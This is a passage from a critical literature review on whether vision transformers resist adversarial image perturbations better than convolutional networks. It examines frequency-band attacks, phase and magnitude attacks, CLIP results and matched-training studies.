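The paper's ResNet-18 test avoids the problem by filling in the missing frequencies from the clean image. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell mostly as the middle and high frequencies of the adversarial image were added. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result and is good support for premise 3 on that dataset.

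The possible enlargement of the small pictures remains a problem for the transformer results, because the paper does not state the transformers' input size. If the researchers attacked and filtered the 32-pixel pictures before enlarging them, a given bandwidth covers the same frequencies for both architectures. If they enlarged the pictures to 224 pixels first, a filter set to a fifth of the full range passes waves of up to 22 cycles per image, more than the 16 that a CIFAR picture can hold. "Low-frequency" damage to the transformer would then cover the convolutional network's entire range, and the contrast between the architectures could be largely an artefact of the enlargement.

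Shao and colleagues' tests also support the claim about transformers. On ImageNet pictures, which did not need to be enlarged, the low-frequency part of the perturbation hurt ViT-B/16, but it hurt their ResNet almost as much. There is therefore better evidence that low-frequency perturbations can hurt transformers than that they hurt transformers more than they hurt convolutional networks.

### Attacks on CLIP

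Research on vision-language models seems to point the other way. One such model, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and it classifies a picture by finding the class description whose vector is closest to the picture's. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that attacks on CLIP tend towards middle and high frequencies. All four CLIP image encoders they tested were vision transformers: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and a version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images.

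On ImageNet, the middle and high frequencies held 89% to 90% of the energy in the attack gradients for the first three encoders, and 95% for the fourth. These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of coefficients in each band. If the low band is a circle with a radius of 40 cycles, the radius of the filter in Nie and colleagues' defence, a flat spectrum would put 90.0% of the energy outside the circle for a 224-pixel image and 95.5% for a 336-pixel one. If that was the boundary, the gradients had an almost flat spectrum, much like the perturbations in *A Fourier Perspective*, and were not concentrated in the high frequencies.

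Nie and colleagues' band-limited attacks are better evidence. The attacks used PGD to move an image's vector as far as possible while keeping the perturbation within one frequency band. Attacks below 30 cycles moved the vector only slightly, especially when the perturbation was limited to under 4 grey levels, while attacks at higher frequencies moved it a long way. A low-frequency attack needed a limit of about 16 grey levels to match the effect of a high-frequency attack with a limit of 2.

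Some of that eightfold difference must come from the size of the bands. A circle with a radius of 30 cycles contains 5.6% of the coefficients. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula, an attacker confined to the circle would therefore need a perturbation about four times as large as one confined to the coefficients outside it, even if every coefficient were equally useful. The factor of four is only a rough guide, because the formula concerns random directions and L2 size. The remaining factor of about two could reflect a real difference in sensitivity. Premise 3 doesn't depend on how much of the difference comes from band size, since an unrestricted attack can use all the high-frequency coefficients at once.

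Nie and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the preference. They define a loss that measures how much an image's vector changes under a low-pass filter, and show that the direction that reduces this loss opposes the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\langle g_{\text{low}},\delta\rangle\approx-\|JP\delta\|_2^2<0.$$

Here $g_{\text{low}}$ is the direction that reduces the loss, $P$ keeps only high frequencies, and $J$ describes how the encoder's output responds to small changes. The derivation assumes that the perturbation already lies almost entirely at high frequencies. Even without that assumption, the right-hand side is negative for any perturbation whose high-frequency part affects the output, including one that is mostly low-frequency. The inequality therefore can't explain why adversarial perturbations would be mostly high-frequency, so that claim depends on the experiments.

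Nie and colleagues tested low-pass filtering as a rival defence, and their results give an estimate of the damage done by each frequency band. A one-grey-level PGD attack reduced CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 0.0%. With the filter, accuracy was 58.1% on clean images and 30.5% on attacked ones. If the attack was computed without the filter, both bands of the perturbation were harmful, since removing the higher frequencies undid roughly half of the damage and the part that passed through the filter still lowered accuracy by 28 points.

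### How far the results conflict

The CLIP results are therefore closer to the CIFAR results for transformers than the two papers' summaries suggest. One paper emphasises low and middle frequencies and the other middle and high ones, but each reports, or at least does not rule out, substantial damage in the band it emphasises less. The remaining difference could come from CLIP's training on captioned pictures, the mostly smaller attacks used against it, or a possible difference in image size. The general design of the network can't be the cause, because both studies include ViT-B/16.

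Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images and uses a vision transformer to encode them. They ran PGD with a limit of 8 grey levels on 400 images from a multiple-choice benchmark and projected the perturbation into a chosen frequency band at every step. The attack success rate was 79.0% for low frequencies, 82.3% for high frequencies and 81.3% without a restriction.

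These rates are compatible with Nie and colleagues' eightfold difference. At 8 grey levels, both restricted attacks did about as well as the unrestricted one, so the test could reveal little about whether one band was easier to exploit. It does show that neither band is necessary for an attack to succeed, which low-frequency attacks had already shown for convolutional networks. A test at one or two grey levels, where Nie and colleagues found the largest difference between the bands, would be much more informative.

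Nie and colleagues tested only CLIP's transformer image encoders, although CLIP's developers also released ResNet versions trained on the same kind of captioned pictures. Their results show that a ViT can be highly sensitive to high-frequency perturbations, but not whether a ResNet with CLIP's training would be more sensitive.

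## Attacks on magnitude and phase, and the low-frequency weakness of transformers

If the frequency explanation is right, transformers should lose their advantage, or even fall behind, when an attack works through low frequencies. The main evidence for a reversal comes from *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, by Gihyun Kim, Juyeop Kim and Jong-Seok Lee, whose final version appeared in 2024. They wanted to compare attacks on an image's pixels, its magnitude (the strength of its waves) and its phase (the position of those waves) within one framework, rather than to build a stronger attack.

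### How the attack works

1. Take the Fourier transform of the image $X$ and split each coefficient into a magnitude $M$ and a phase $\phi$, so that $\mathcal{F}\{X\}=M\cdot e^{j\phi}$.
2. Choose what to perturb. A magnitude attack multiplies each magnitude by a number, a phase attack adds an angle to each phase, and a pixel attack leaves the spectrum alone and adds a number to each pixel value.
3. Set any negative magnitudes to zero, invert the transform, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
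4. Run the classifier on the result and adjust the perturbation by gradient descent. Stop after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the loss fails to improve five times in a row.

One formula covers all three attacks:

$$X'=\mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\Big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{\mathrm{clip}_{0,\infty}(M\otimes\delta_{\text{mag}})\cdot e^{j(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}\Big).$$

The magnitude attack is multiplicative because magnitudes in a photograph cover a very wide range, and because Kim, Kim and Lee found that an additive version did not optimise well.

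The attack minimises

$$\text{Loss}=\lambda\cdot L_2(X',X)-\mathrm{CE}(f(X'),y),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the true label and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. A large $\lambda$ keeps the perturbation faint, and a small one lets the attack do more damage. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack can go on distorting an image that the network already misclassifies, until the L2 penalty stops it. The final perturbation is therefore not necessarily the smallest one that works.

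### The networks and the common scale

Kim, Kim and Lee attacked public checkpoints of ResNet50, ResNet152, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, Swin-B and DeiT-S. They used photographs from the same 2017 competition as Benz and colleagues, and tried eight values of $\lambda$ between 1 and 1,000,000.

The same $\lambda$ can produce perturbations of different sizes for different attacks and networks. They therefore plotted attack success rate against peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

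$$\text{PSNR}=-20\log_{10}(\text{root-mean-square pixel change}).$$

A higher PSNR means a fainter perturbation. A PSNR of 30 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 8.1 grey levels, 40 dB to 2.6, 50 dB to 0.8 and 60 dB to 0.26. For images of the same size, PSNR measures the L2 size of the perturbation on a logarithmic scale, regardless of its frequency.

Testing a wide range of perturbation sizes matters because which network is more robust can depend on the size. In a preliminary FGSM test, DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets above 40 dB but about equally vulnerable at 30 to 35 dB.

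### Results

With large enough perturbations, all three attacks fooled every network on nearly every image. With smaller perturbations, the pixel attack was strongest against both ResNets, and the phase attack was strongest against the ViTs and Swin-B. DeiT-S was an exception, which Kim, Kim and Lee attributed to its training with a convolutional network as a teacher.

The ranking of the networks also depended on the attack. Where success rates were fairly high, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under the pixel attack but more vulnerable under the magnitude and phase attacks. The corollary allows for this reversal, which disappeared above about 45 to 50 dB, where success rates were low. In that range, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets under the magnitude and phase attacks, and the ResNets were the most vulnerable under the pixel attack. The transformers'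 advantage in the founding studies appeared with perturbations smaller than one grey level, so the reversal occurs mostly with larger perturbations than the frequency explanation was meant to cover.

Kim, Kim and Lee divided the spectrum into ten regions and measured the phase attack's distortion in each. The distortion was mostly in the high-frequency regions for ResNet50 and in the low-frequency regions for the transformers. They then tested two restricted versions of the attack, one limited to the two lowest regions and the other to the highest. Against ResNet50, the high-frequency version was more effective than the unrestricted attack. Against ViT-B, the unrestricted attack was the most effective and the high-frequency version was the least effective.

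The restricted attacks are better evidence than the distortion pattern because they show the effect of perturbing each frequency band alone. Their results are consistent with Shao and colleagues' finding that a ViT resists high-frequency perturbations better than a ResNet.

### Analysis: equal phase shifts move strong waves further

The phase attack has a built-in tendency towards low frequencies, whichever network it attacks. Shifting the phase of a wave of amplitude $a$ by an angle $\theta$ changes the image by at most

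$$2a\sin(\theta/2).$$

A phase shift of $\theta=0.2$ radians changes a wave of amplitude 10 by about 2.0 and a wave of amplitude 1 by about 0.2, so the perturbation to the stronger wave has a hundred times as much energy. To change the weak wave by 1.0, an attacker must shift it by 1.05 radians, but the strong wave by only 0.1. In photographs, the strong waves are the low-frequency ones.

The magnitude attack has the same tendency. Multiplying both magnitudes by 1.2 changes the first wave by 2 and the second by 0.2.

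Adam, the optimiser Kim, Kim and Lee used, probably strengthens this effect. It rescales the gradient separately for each variable, so early in the run it changes all the phases by similar angles. If the angles were equal, the perturbation would have the same balance of frequencies as the photograph.

A phase attack would therefore produce roughly the low-frequency distortion seen in the transformers by default, so the distortion is only weak evidence that they are especially sensitive to low frequencies. The ResNet50 result is more informative because the attack had to make large phase shifts in weak waves to produce a mostly high-frequency perturbation. This suggests that high frequencies were unusually useful against that network.

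The high-frequency attack is also limited because a phase shift can change a wave by at most twice its amplitude. If a photograph's content in the highest frequency region has a root-mean-square size of one grey level, the attack can change the image by at most two grey levels, measured the same way. This limit could make the attack look weak on any network. But it depends only on the photographs, so it can't explain why the attack worked well on ResNet50 and badly on ViT-B.

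### Analysis: a pixel attack can reach every phase-attacked image

Suppose a phase attack turns $X$ into $X'$. A pixel attack can produce exactly the same image by setting

$$\delta_{\text{pixel}}=X'-X.$$

The two images have the same PSNR and the classifier gives both the same answer, so for any $\lambda$, the lowest loss the pixel attack can reach is no higher than the lowest loss the phase attack can reach. At equal PSNR, a perfect pixel attack would do at least as well as the phase attack.

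When the phase attack outperforms the pixel attack, the pixel optimisation has failed to find a more effective perturbation that was available to it. The result therefore can't show that ViTs have a separate weakness to phase, but it does show that phases are convenient variables in a search for perturbations that fool them.

Several of Kim, Kim and Lee's results show the optimiser missing better solutions. An attack that perturbs magnitude, phase and pixels together can copy any of the single attacks, so it should be at least as strong as the best of them. On every network it did no better than the pixel attack, even where the phase attack alone had beaten the pixel attack. Perturbing magnitude and phase together was weaker against transformers than perturbing either alone, and they suggested that the extra variables made optimisation harder. On ResNet50, the unrestricted phase attack missed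 stronger perturbations that the high-frequency phase attack found, although it could have used the same ones.

The same paper's preliminary tests include a stronger pixel attack, Carlini–Wagner, which fooled the six networks on about 65% to 100% of images at PSNRs between roughly 57 and 75 dB. At 57 dB, the root-mean-square change is about a third of a grey level. The three attacks in the new framework already had low success rates above 45 to 50 dB. This comparison is approximate because it depends on how PSNR is averaged over images, but the gap is large. The ResNets were again more vulnerable overall under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The phase attack therefore reverses the ranking at perturbation sizes where a stronger pixel attack, which does not reverse it, already fools the networks on nearly every image.

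One possible cause of the shortfall is the step size. All three attacks used a learning rate of 0.005, and Adam's first step moves each variable by about that amount. In a pixel attack, this changes every pixel by 1.3 grey levels, which gives a PSNR of 46 dB. In a phase attack, a step of 0.005 radians changes each wave by 0.5% of its amplitude. For a photograph whose pixel values vary by about 60 grey levels around their mean, this amounts to 0.3 grey levels, or 59 dB. The phase attack could therefore search more finely at first, although Adam's later steps can be smaller.

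### The nonlinearity account

Kim, Kim and Lee attribute the phase attack's success to how the networks respond as a perturbation grows. They look at the features, which are the output of the second-to-last layer. Adding a perturbation in small equal steps would move the features of a linear network along a straight line, but in a nonlinear network the features can turn away from the direction the attacker intended.

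To measure this, they took a finished perturbation $\delta=X'-X$ and moved the image along $X+\epsilon\delta$, with $\epsilon$ rising from 0 to 1. At each point they measured the angle $\theta_\epsilon$ by which the path of the features turned, which is zero for a straight path. For ViT-B and Swin-B, the pixel attack's perturbations produced sharp turns, while the phase attack's kept the angle small. They concluded that a pixel attack suits these networks badly because it changes the input linearly, whereas a phase attack changes it nonlinearly.

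The measurements don't show an advantage of nonlinear perturbation, because in both cases the test adds a pixel difference in a straight line. The small angles show that some straight directions in pixel space move a ViT's features steadily towards a wrong answer. The phase attack found these directions and the pixel attack did not, which supports the view that the pixel attack was not optimised well enough.

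Earlier work from the same group gives a reason why it might. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) moved ImageNet images along the FGSM direction in 50 small steps. The features of ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, moved in an almost straight line, while those of ViT-B/16 and Swin-T turned sharply in the first steps. The images whose features turned most sharply also best resisted a ten-step gradient attack.

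Kim, Park and colleagues then moved each image a short distance in a random direction and recomputed the FGSM direction. When the attack started from this new position, the features moved in a nearly straight line, and the attack caused a misclassification after a shorter distance. They inferred that a transformer's decision boundary lies close to the original image but is hard to find.

The experiment does not support an inference that strong. The random jump changed a typical pixel by about 13 grey levels, and by 51 for ViT-B/16, so a boundary close to the jumped image may still be far from the original image.

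The curvature is a possible alternative to the frequency explanation, since a path that bends could make gradient attacks fail at any frequency. It is not unique to transformers. Self-attention, layer normalisation and the GELU activation function all contributed to it, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that uses the last two, behaved like the transformers. The curvature could help explain why ConvNeXt-S did so much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD in Shao and colleagues' tests. But ViT-B/16 lost far less and stayed well ahead of the ResNet, so a badly guided attack can't account for all of the ViT's advantage at that size.

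### Whether transformers depend more on phase

Kim, Kim and Lee offer a second kind of evidence, from unattacked images. They combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another and recorded which photograph's class the network chose.

| Network | Class of the phase image | Class of the magnitude image | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

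Neither network could recognise much from magnitudes alone, but ViT-B's predictions followed the phases far more often. The authors took this to explain why ViT-B was vulnerable to the phase attack.

ViT-B's reliance on phase could equally be a strength. ViT-B recognised a third of the phase images even though every wave had the wrong magnitude, while ResNet50 recognised almost none. This shows that ViT-B can use phase when magnitude is unreliable, but the experiment didn't measure how much a small, chosen change in phase would alter its output. Inferring that ViT-B is sensitive to such changes requires premise 2 again, which treats reliance as a guide to sensitivity.

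Another test reduced all the magnitudes or all the phases by the same proportion. Both networks performed better with reduced magnitudes than with reduced phases, and ViT-B still scored 85.6% with magnitudes cut by 90%. But that cut also reduces every pixel value by 90%, which produces a much darker copy of the same picture, whereas shrinking the phases moves the waves relative to one another and scrambles the layout. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the networks respond to an attacker who changes each magnitude separately.

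Kim, Kim and Lee also compared attention maps for DeiT-S before and after attacks of about 50 dB. The average correlation was 0.873 for the magnitude attack, 0.886 for the phase attack and 0.918 for the pixel attack. By these figures, the magnitude attack disturbed attention slightly more than the phase attack, though it was mostly weaker. They suggested, however, that the phase attack is more effective because it disturbs attention most.

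### A partial replication

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, ran the same attacks on ImageNet with $\lambda$ fixed at 50,000. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for networks with adversarial training, meaning training on attacked images.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ViT-B/16, adversarially trained |
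|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Pixel | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 29.5 | 63.3 |
| Magnitude | 13.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| Phase | 12.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 66.0 |
| Magnitude and phase | 9.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 63.7 |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 63.1 |

For the ordinarily trained networks, the phase and magnitude attacks hurt the transformers more than ResNet-50, as in the original study. But the pixel attack was stronger than the phase attack on ViT-B/16. This does not clearly contradict the original study, because Amerehi and Healy did not match the attacks by PSNR, so the pixel attack may have made larger changes.

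In the adversarially trained pair, the phase attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 points and ViT-B/16's by less than 2, so weakness to phase attacks is evidently not inherent to the ViT design. The size of the gap is unreliable, because the two networks come from different research groups and the pixel attack must be weak if it lowers the ViT's accuracy by fewer than five points. With $\lambda$ fixed, the penalty may have kept the perturbations very small.

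*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, attributes the phase weakness to self-attention. But Kim, Kim and Lee left identifying the responsible components to future work, and none of these experiments changes only the attention layers of a network.

### Low-frequency attacks on convolutional networks

Before vision transformers appeared, two studies showed that convolutional networks are also vulnerable to low-frequency attacks. Guo and colleagues tried two cut-offs in their Carlini–Wagner attack that were lower than the one already described, which was about 14 cycles per image. The table shows their cut-offs converted to cycles per image for 224-pixel images, and their errors converted to PSNR, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1.

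| Highest frequency allowed in each direction | Attack success rate | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100.0% | 45.6 dB |
| 14 cycles | 100.0% | 41.6 dB |
| 7 cycles | 95.5% | 37.9 dB |
| 3.5 cycles | 56.0% | 38.1 dB |

The attack still fooled the network on nearly every image when it was restricted to waves of at most 7 cycles, with a root-mean-square perturbation of about three grey levels.

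Guo and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on images with random noise. Low-frequency noise caused more errors than full-spectrum noise of the same size, and noise limited to frequencies below about 14 cycles caused the most. This helps an attacker who can only query the network, because random guesses succeed more often. Restricting the Boundary Attack to low frequencies cut the median number of queries by three quarters, to about 1,000.

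Sharma and colleagues found that the benefit of restricting perturbations to low frequencies depends on the target. They used a version of PGD with momentum and limited perturbations to 16 grey levels when any wrong answer counted as success. Against NASNet, a convolutional network with ordinary training, the low-frequency attack was less effective than the unrestricted one. Against an adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack was more effective with one step, but not with ten. They explained that the restriction helps only while the unrestricted attack can't consistently find effective perturbations.

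The phase attack may work against ViTs for the same reason. Like a low-frequency mask, it allows fewer perturbations than a pixel attack does, so it can outperform the pixel attack only when the latter has not found the strongest perturbation available to it.

The adversarially trained network was roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as NASNet, although it resisted unrestricted ones much better. This pattern did not hold for the small images of CIFAR-10, where restricting an attack on an adversarially trained network to the lowest 4 × 4 cosine coefficients cut the attack's success rate from 54.6% to 26.5%.

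Neither study included a transformer. Together they show that a successful low-frequency attack on a ViT is not by itself evidence of a weakness specific to transformers.

### Whether equal PSNR is a fair comparison

Comparing two networks at equal PSNR is reasonable when the perturbations lie in the same frequency band, but the phase attack's perturbations were mostly high-frequency for ResNet50 and mostly low-frequency for ViT-B. Two such perturbations can have the same L2 size and look quite different to a person.

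Sharma and colleagues found that, at 16 grey levels, unrestricted perturbations were imperceptible, but low-frequency ones were visible when the mask kept 128 × 128 or fewer of the 299 × 299 coefficients. The pictures remained easy to recognise. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) also reports that low-frequency changes were perceptible, so its attacks use only middle and high frequencies.

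Comparing attacks at equal PSNR therefore tends to favour low-frequency perturbations if the attacks have to be invisible, and it may exaggerate the transformers' weakness to them. Kim, Kim and Lee partly answered this concern by repeating their comparisons with three measures of perceived image quality, and they found similar trends. One of the measures, LPIPS, compares images using the features of a trained classification network, so it is not fully independent of the kind of system under test.

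PSNR can also make a harmless change look large. Wani and colleagues note that translating an image mainly alters its phases. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 10 grey levels, shifting the image sideways by one pixel gives a PSNR of about 28 dB. That would be a huge perturbation in these experiments, but few people would notice it. Phase changes can therefore be less visible than their L2 size suggests, at least when they move neighbouring features together.

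The visibility of a perturbation matters less for the frequency explanation than for security. The explanation concerns how far a network's output moves under a perturbation of a given size, so the L2 norm is a legitimate measure of size if the attacks on both networks use the same frequency band and are equally well optimised.

### More direct tests of the corollary

In Shao and colleagues' tests with filtered perturbations, the ViT's advantage over the ResNet shrank at low frequencies but did not clearly reverse, which supports the weaker form of the corollary. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* also found low-frequency damage in transformers, but the doubts about image size described earlier apply to this finding.

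Malik and colleagues came closer to a proper test by running low-frequency PGD attacks on both transformers and convolutional networks. Swin, a transformer, withstood the attacks about as well as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, which is hard to reconcile with a low-frequency weakness common to all transformers.

It also conflicts with the idea that the phase attack tests low-frequency sensitivity. Swin-B was more vulnerable than either ViT to Kim, Kim and Lee's phase and magnitude attacks, and in Amerehi and Healy's experiment both attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. The studies may define low frequencies differently and may have used different Swin checkpoints. But if Swin were so vulnerable to phase attacks because it is sensitive to low-frequency changes, a low-frequency attack of 16 grey levels should have done much more damage.

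## Whether the difference survives matched training

Premise 4 attributes the transformers' robustness to their architecture, but the networks in the original studies also differed in size and training. Later studies matched the networks more closely. However, the main robustness comparison did not measure frequency dependence, and the main frequency comparison used random noise instead of adversarial attacks.

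### What differed between the early checkpoints

Shao and colleagues compared a ViT-B/16, which had 87 million parameters and was pre-trained on 14 million images, to a ResNet with 25 million parameters trained only on ImageNet. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that such comparisons cannot show which architecture is more robust, because the networks differ in both size and training.

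The usual training recipes also differ. ResNet training normally uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), little data augmentation, and a learning rate that drops tenfold at fixed points. DeiT, a recipe for training ViTs on ImageNet alone, lowers the learning rate gradually and uses the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight. It also uses heavy augmentation: RandAugment distorts images at random, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Some DeiT networks are also trained to imitate the outputs of a convolutional "teacher" network, a method called distillation.

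Shao and colleagues' own results show how much these choices matter. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 0.001 (a quarter of a grey level), for four networks with essentially the same ViT-B/16 design.

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeiT recipe, ImageNet only | 20.4% |
| Pre-training on 14 million images | 39.8% |
| DeiT recipe with distillation | 42.7% |
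| Sharpness-aware minimisation, ImageNet only | 59.8% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The network trained this way was the most robust of the four, even though it had neither extra data nor heavy augmentation. Robustness varied by 39 percentage points within this one design, more than the 27-point gap between the pre-trained ViT-B/16 and the ResNet. The least robust version was about as robust as SEResNet50 (21.6%), a convolutional network that reweights its channels.

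These figures show that robustness depends heavily on training, but they don't show that frequency dependence also varies with training. Shao and colleagues' main tests with filtered perturbations left out three of these four networks, so they can't show whether the more robust versions were also less sensitive to high frequencies.

Shao and colleagues worry that a common recipe could favour some architectures. That is a good reason to compare separately tuned networks when asking which available network is harder to fool, but it doesn't help with premise 4. Designers also presumably tuned these networks for accuracy on clean images, so even well-tuned networks may not be as robust as their architectures allow.

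### How far Bai and colleagues matched the training

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) with DeiT-S (22 million). They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. But each network kept its usual optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and only DeiT-S had heavy augmentation. Shao and colleagues say this study used the same training setting for every model, which is inaccurate for this comparison.

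Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. This 4.3-point difference is about a sixth of the gap between Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 and ResNet. With 50,000 test images, it is too large to be sampling error, though another training run could change it. At a limit of 4 grey levels, AutoAttack reduced both networks to 0%.

Bai and colleagues then trained the networks on adversarial images, using a one-step attack with a limit of 4 grey levels. The table shows their accuracy in percent against attacks with the same limit.

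| Network | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S, transformer recipe | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S, ResNet recipe | 59.9 | 31.9 | – |

Bai and colleagues removed the nine-point gap under AutoAttack by changing only the ResNet's activation function, from ReLU to GELU, the usual choice in transformers. A network applies its activation function to individual values between its linear layers. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives it a sharp corner at zero, while GELU is smooth. They made the change because earlier work had found that the sharp corner weakens adversarial training.

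They concluded that convolutional networks can match transformers by properly adopting the transformers' training recipes. However, an activation function is part of the network, not the training procedure, so on a literal reading of premise 4, this gap did come from the architecture. But activation functions have no obvious connection with patches or attention, so the gap doesn't support the idea that attention protects a network by smoothing away fine detail.

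Bai and colleagues had difficulty training both networks with a fully shared recipe. The ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and was unstable with heavy augmentation. DeiT-S reached only about 4% robust accuracy against a five-step attack until they phased in its augmentation over the first ten epochs. These failures support Shao and colleagues' concern that a shared recipe can favour one architecture.

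The last row of the table is still the closest Bai and colleagues came to training both architectures adversarially with one recipe. Under the ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S was about as robust as the ReLU ResNet and eight points behind the GELU version, so the transformer's advantage disappeared without its own recipe. This doesn't mean that convolutional networks are inherently more robust, because DeiT-S's low clean accuracy shows that the ResNet's recipe suited it badly.

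Augmentation had an even larger effect in a test with visible patches. Bai and colleagues pasted four textured patches onto each image, covering at most 10% of it. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but adding RandAugment and CutMix to the ResNet's training raised its accuracy to 52.4%. Augmentation was enough to remove a 28-point gap that someone comparing only the original networks might have attributed to architecture, although this attack is very different from a quarter-grey-level perturbation.

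### What a closed gap leaves to explain

Among adversarially trained networks with GELU, there is no robustness difference left to explain. But the frequency explanation was proposed for ordinarily trained networks and smaller perturbations, and in that setting Bai and colleagues still found a gap of 4.3 points. Frequency dependence might explain that gap, but so might the differences in optimiser and augmentation.

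Frequency could also explain the larger gap between the public checkpoints even if premise 4 is false. Suppose that pre-training makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies, and that this makes it harder to fool. The first three premises could then hold for those checkpoints, and the close correlation in Shao and colleagues' results would have a causal explanation. But that explanation would depend on how the transformers were trained, so a convolutional network with suitable training should gain the same protection.

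Matched training could remove the robustness gap between the two architectures but leave a difference in frequency dependence. Two networks can be equally hard to fool overall even if attacks on one work mainly through fine detail and attacks on the other mainly through coarse structure. If only the frequency difference remained, it would be a property of the architectures. It would also count against the frequency explanation, because the transformer's lower sensitivity to high frequencies would not have made it more robust to an unrestricted attack.

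### Noise sensitivity under a shared recipe

Park and Kim provide the best evidence that the contrast in frequency sensitivity survives matched training. They tested the models with random noise in frequency bands, each about 11 cycles per image wide for a 224-pixel picture, or a tenth of the range from zero to the highest frequency. The ResNet's accuracy fell most under high-frequency noise, while the ViT's fell most under low-frequency noise.

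Park and Kim report in their appendix that they gave the ResNet and the ViT the same DeiT-style training. They trained both networks from scratch for 300 epochs with AdamW, using the same initial learning rate and schedule. The augmentation included RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing, which blanks out part of an image. They used this recipe on both CIFAR and ImageNet, so the training was matched whichever of these datasets they used for the noise test.

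This rules out differences in pre-training data, optimiser or augmentation as the cause of the contrast. Training could still contribute, because a recipe designed for transformers might leave a ResNet unusually sensitive to fine detail. The networks also differed in size. Park and Kim mainly used ResNet-50 and ViT-Ti, the "tiny" version, which has roughly a quarter as many parameters. They chose models with comparable training speeds.

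Because the noise is random, the test measures only average-case sensitivity. It supports an architectural difference in frequency sensitivity, but it can't show that this difference affects adversarial robustness.

The evidence from perturbation spectra is less clear-cut. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* reports an experiment with DeepFool, an attack that looks for a very small perturbation by repeatedly approximating the boundaries between classes as flat. The perturbations for a ViT spread over almost the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 and BiT clustered around low frequencies. BiT's larger pre-training set therefore did not by itself give it a wide spectrum.

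Taken alone, the DeepFool result is nearly the opposite of what the frequency explanation suggests, since the perturbations for the convolutional networks should have been the more high-frequency ones. It also differs from the phase attack result, in which the distortion for ResNet50 was mostly high-frequency. It doesn't contradict Park and Kim's noise test, which measured damage rather than energy, but it makes it hard to describe either architecture by one typical perturbation spectrum.

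### Distillation and training data

Distillation changes how a network learns but leaves its architecture almost the same, so it is a useful test of premise 4. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee checked whether DeiT-S's convolutional teacher had caused its ResNet-like weakness to the pixel attack. A version trained without distillation was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the ViTs and Swin-B.

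If the teacher was the cause, the reported contrast between transformers and convolutional networks depends partly on training. The comparison is only indirect evidence about frequency, though, because distillation may have made the pixel attack easier to optimise against DeiT-S without making the model more sensitive to fine detail.

Shao and colleagues also found that the distilled DeiT-B/16 was about twice as robust as the undistilled one, at 42.7% against 20.4%. This casts doubt on the simple account of distillation, in which imitating a convolutional network makes a transformer less robust by making it depend on fragile high-frequency patterns. Either the teacher passed on little high-frequency sensitivity, or another effect of distillation outweighed it. The two studies used different network sizes and attacks, so both results could be correct.

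Kim, Kim and Lee also compared ViT-B pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection with a version trained only on standard ImageNet. The extra data made the network more robust to larger perturbations (PSNR below 45 dB), especially under the magnitude and phase attacks. Above 45 dB, the network trained on more data was more vulnerable, particularly under the pixel attack.

The gap in Shao and colleagues' results is largest at a perturbation limit of 0.001, which corresponds to a PSNR of at least 60 dB. Kim, Kim and Lee's comparison suggests that larger pre-training sets should not have helped the transformers at that limit. But Benz and colleagues' pre-trained ViT-B/16 resisted small PGD perturbations slightly better than their version trained only on ImageNet. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that pre-training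 made ViTs more robust under AutoAttack but made Swin less robust. The effect of more pre-training data evidently varies, even among transformers.

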